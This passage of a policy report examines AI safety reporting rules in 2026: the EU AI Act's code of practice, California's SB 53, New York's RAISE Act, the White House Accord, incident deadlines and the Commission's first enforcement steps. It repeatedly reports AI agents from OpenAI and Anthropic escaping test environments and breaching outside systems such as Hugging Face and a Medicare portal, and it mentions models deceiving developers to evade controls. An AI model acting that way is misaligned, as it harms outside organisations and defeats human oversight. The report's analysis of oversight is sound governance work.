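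The industry's Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds can put a careful company at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The two sides disagree less on this than they seem to. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may need a way to coordinate, and the institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause if leading companies in several countries stop at the same time and everyone can verify it. The institute complains that nobody has specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ends.

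Companies can also complain that the standards are unrealistic or political. The first complaint has some force against SaferAI's comparison with aviation and nuclear power, but companies could reach 54% by copying one another, whether or not that ideal is achievable. The second applies more to the *AI Safety Index*, which gives credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still be careful. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but the experts choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell how much these two indicators count. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told IEEE Spectrum that the index was meant "not to shame anybody", but companies would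 have more reason to trust it if they could see how each expert reached a grade.

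## Reporting rules and who follows them

Outside graders can use only what a company chooses to publish. Reporting rules are meant to reduce that choice by requiring developers to describe their tests, safeguards and accidents on a schedule, to the public or to a regulator. Some are laws and others are unenforceable promises, though they are often worded similarly.

### Laws and pledges

The European Union has the most demanding rules. According to CSET, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks (roughly, harms that could spread on a large scale), report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to meet these requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in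 some other way that it obeys the law.

In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

The other instruments are voluntary. The OECD runs a questionnaire based on a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023, during the "Hiroshima process". An industry alliance in China organised safety commitments in December 2024, which are separate from China's binding rules on public chatbots. The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

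| Instrument | Whom it covers | What they report, and to whom | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with the strictest duties for the most advanced models | Risk assessments and serious incidents, to the Commission's AI Office | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Hiroshima framework | Any organisation that volunteers | Answers to a questionnaire, which the OECD publishes | Nobody verifies the answers | None |
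| Chinese pledges | 17 companies | Promises on testing, security and openness, with no fixed report | No regulator | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A safety framework and model reports, to the public; serious incidents, to the state's emergency office | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
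| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A safety framework, to the public; incidents, to the state | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Promises on controls and audits | An external auditor | None |

A developer can meet several of these demands with one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical company, draws mainly on the EU code and also on SB 53.

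The laws differ more in what counts as an incident. Most of SB 53's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The known damage at Hugging Face was stolen credentials, so that breach would probably qualify only under this category, if at all. The EU code, by contrast, explicitly lists cyberattacks.

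### Who has signed

The EU code had 26 signatories at its launch in August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). By 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

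The number of signatories fell from 26 to 21, but all the large companies that Kroet mentions are still on the list. The number of signatures is a poor measure because a start-up without an advanced model counts as much as OpenAI. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected only about 5 to 15 providers to face the strictest duties, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The share of those providers that have signed would be more informative, and Meta's absence would lower it far more than the loss of five small firms.

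That group could also grow. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the group if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The drafters warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or let providers contest it quickly.

At least 20 organisations had filed Hiroshima reports by the end of 2025. They ranged from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to Japanese telecoms companies, so this count also combines leading developers with firms that mostly use models built by others. The 17 Chinese signatories include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which joined neither the EU code nor the Seoul commitments.

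Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. Meta and Nvidia were willing to sign this pledge, which cannot lead to a fine, but not a code that helps a regulator decide whether they have broken the law. They may have had other reasons for accepting the accord and not the code, since the accord is also much less detailed.

### "State of the art" without a method

The EU code's rule on risk modelling looks strict but leaves companies a lot of freedom. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk, model how the harm could come about, and then estimate its probability and severity. The methods must be "at least state-of-the-art".

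The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. It defines best practice as what providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. Neither definition specifies a method of risk modelling, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on one.

The signatory can also choose how to express its estimate. The code gives three examples of acceptable formats, which might look like this for one invented risk:

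| Format | What the company could submit |
|---|---|
| A score in words | "Moderate" |
| A matrix in words | Probability: unlikely; impact: high |
| A matrix in numbers | 1% to 5% a year; €100 million to €1 billion in damage |

The AI Office can use only the last row to compare two companies, and even those ranges are consistent with an expected loss anywhere from €1 million to €50 million a year. A company that wrote "moderate" could revise its private estimate fivefold without changing its report.

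However, the estimate doesn't arrive alone. It forms part of a Model Report, which the company must normally give to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The report must contain:

- the reasons why the company considers the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each;
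- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities;
- any available reports from the outside evaluators and security reviewers who took part.

Requiring random samples is sensible because it prevents a company from showing only its best transcripts. A signatory must generally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

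Signatories must also forecast, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, when one of their models will pass the next risk tier in their own framework. The AI Office could eventually compare these forecasts with what happened and learn which companies' forecasts tend to be wrong. The public will see much less, since a company has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

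*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo from the think tank The Future Society and researchers at Oxford, tries to make the standard usable. It argues that providers cannot decide what the state of the art is if it goes beyond what they accept. Any expert should be able to propose a method, and the AI Office would judge whether companies can feasibly adopt it, whether its benefit justifies the burden, and whether outsiders can verify the results. The office would list accepted methods in a register and restrict access to sensitive details.

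The cyber risk models from Murray and colleagues would do well on the first criterion because their method is public. They do less well on burden, because they need so many expert estimates, and would do worst on verification. Applying the criteria strictly might therefore leave almost no risk models in the register.

The code's vagueness is defensible. A law that named one method in 2025 would have tied a field that had barely started to that method, and given companies little reason to try anything better. But the vagueness will also make it hard for the AI Office to prove that a company's modelling fell short. The office could easily penalise a company for a missing report, but penalising one for a poor report would lead to a dispute between experts.

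### Deadlines and the Medicare breach

The code is much more precise about incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

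OpenAI had documented its breach of the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August. If the code's timetable had applied, a report would have been due by 17 August at the latest. OpenAI sent its email 24 days after that date.

Samwald and colleagues split the report into stages to accommodate a company that wants to finish investigating first, as OpenAI did. The initial report covers what the company knows about the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

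The deadline would not have made OpenAI discover the breach any sooner, because it is counted from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. Under the code, signatories are supposed to look for incidents, for example in police reports and the news. But a company that searches less thoroughly will have fewer deadlines to meet, and a regulator may not be able to distinguish it from a company whose agents behave well.

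The code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. A near miss can require a company to revise its Model Report, and a report about a serious incident can include data on near misses. A developer whose agent got into an outside system but did nothing serious might therefore not have to tell the AI Office for months, even though such cases are among the most useful for finding faults.

### The Commission's first four months

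The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It has used them quickly but has so far only asked questions.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 or 29 August 2026 | First formal requests for information |
| 9 October | Scientific Panel meets about the agents' breaches |
| October to 6 November | Specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 24 November | Commission has both companies' replies |
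| December 2026 or January 2027 | Formal proceedings expected |

The AI Office made its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Some of these companies may not have to publish yet, because models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Still, publishing a summary is one of the law's easier duties, and the number of companies gives some idea of how far they lag without pressure.

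The later questions were about the breaches themselves. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the Commission sent them on 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a request in October, so there may have been more than one round of questions.

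Virkkunen's account is the best evidence so far of how the reporting duty works in practice. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It had to ask how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, so the reports had not given it a reliable count. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

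Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies, which arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. Nobody had been penalised at that point.

A case would have to settle whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

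Under that answer, the law covers the damage, but it is unclear whether it covers a company's precautions beforehand. If the rules apply only after an escape, a company could argue that it had no earlier duty to secure the test environment. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding this problem by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code partly supports this approach, since its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout development, including before release.

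If a company answers the Commission's questions inadequately, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, and in extreme cases it can restrict or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In September the Commission was still building the secure facilities it would need to test the most advanced models.

### What governments themselves have adopted

The simplest way to track governments is to count their policies. The OECD's online database of national AI strategies, laws and programmes is useful for checking whether a country has acted at all. But a law, like a company's published framework, is only a commitment, and carrying it out takes people and equipment.

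On that measure the EU started from a low base. In 2025 the code's drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team working on the AI Act to 200. They also complained that nobody there was responsible for tracking where AI development was heading. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser now support the office. In November the office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to one of its advisory bodies, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. So somebody is now doing at least part of that tracking.

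A list of national AI institutes has the same weakness as a list of laws. Ten governments and blocs founded an international network of such institutes in 2024, but the institutes' powers and skills vary greatly. The UK's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, but the drafters held it up as a model because it had recruited leading experts from AI companies through faster hiring and higher pay. The EU has strong legal powers but too few people who can judge what companies send it. As long as few governments have both, companies will probably keep doing many safety assessments themselves, which the UN's scientific panel pointed out as a problem.

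### Companies that use AI, and models anyone can download

Much more is known about the use of AI than about the precautions users take. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. They put the share at more than half the population in some countries, but probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. No comparable figure exists for how many hospitals, banks or employers test a model before relying on it.

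EU law will supply some of this, but slowly. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as machines and deepfakes have needed a label. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had signed a code on such labelling by the end of July. The safety code is separate and has about a ninth as many signatories. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, would reveal more about how companies deploy AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that a package of amendments postponed most of these rules to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028.

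Reporting rules are harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have published some of the most widely used ones, declined to sign the EU code. The AI Act still applies to their models, because its open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. But several of the code's tools work badly for open-weight models even if the developer cooperates, because a company can't recall downloaded copies or see how people use them. Samwald and colleagues suggest watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, but this will catch only what people post or investigators recover.

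Signatories also don't have to protect a closed model's weights if anybody can already download a more capable model. This exemption is sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weights, but it means that each stronger open release reduces the number of closed models that signatories must protect.

### Why a company would comply

The Commission offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits probably helped persuade most of the large American developers to sign. However, under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies to face a possible formal investigation, both signed it.

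Maximum fines differ greatly between jurisdictions. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million in the EU. In California, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about every 26 minutes. If a regulator would discover only one concealed incident in ten, the expected fine for hiding one falls to at most €60 million in the EU and $100,000 in California, and a developer might accept the Californian figure to avoid bad publicity.

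There is no record yet of how AI companies respond to such fines. The nearest evidence comes from another EU law, the Digital Markets Act. The Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under it in July 2026, and in September Google stopped favouring its own services in its search results, according to etailment. This suggests that the largest companies take EU penalties seriously, though one case can't show that the fine caused the change.

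Audits, by contrast, raise the chance that somebody notices a broken promise. The code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed the process. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These requirements go well beyond the companies' own frameworks, since Stelling and colleagues had found no company that promised outside evaluators this kind of freedom. The White House Accord also provides for an external auditor, but no law requires a signatory to act on what the auditor finds.

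Fear of lawsuits can make a company write less down. The code tries to reduce that fear by stating that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, however, gives companies a reason to keep records. It treats software as a product, and if a company fails to hand over relevant evidence, a court can presume that its product was defective. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims still have to show that they suffered a kind of harm it covers, and many harms from AI, such as damage to public debate, would not count.

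Insurers and large customers could put pressure on developers without any new law. An insurer could charge a developer less if its safeguards had survived an outside attack, and a government could refuse to buy a model unless it saw the full Model Report. Insurers would first need loss records that reporting rules are only beginning to generate. A government buyer is in a stronger position today, but only if it has several suitable suppliers and is willing to turn one down.

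### Does reporting produce only paperwork?

Critics of reporting rules can point to the events of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the world's most detailed code a year before their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had frameworks, evaluations and people responsible for risk, but these did not prevent the breaches. Staff can also fill a Model Report with results that nobody at the AI Office has time to read, when they could have been securing the test environment. Small developers bear a heavier burden relative to their size, although the code allows them simpler reports.

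Defenders can reply that the rules had barely started to operate. The Commission could not yet enforce them when the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It sent formal requests within weeks of gaining its powers, and it is now asking how the two companies have changed their risk assessments since the breaches. Without earlier documents, it would have nothing to compare their answers with. Insiders can also dispute written claims, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel.

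The reply is convincing about investigations after an accident but weaker about prevention. A report reduces risk only if somebody acts differently because of it, for example by delaying a release or fixing a fault before it causes harm. The AI Office could track this by publishing how often it questioned a Model Report, how often the company then changed its safeguards or plans, and how many incidents it first heard about from someone other than the developer. The critics would be right if the first two numbers stayed near zero while the third grew.
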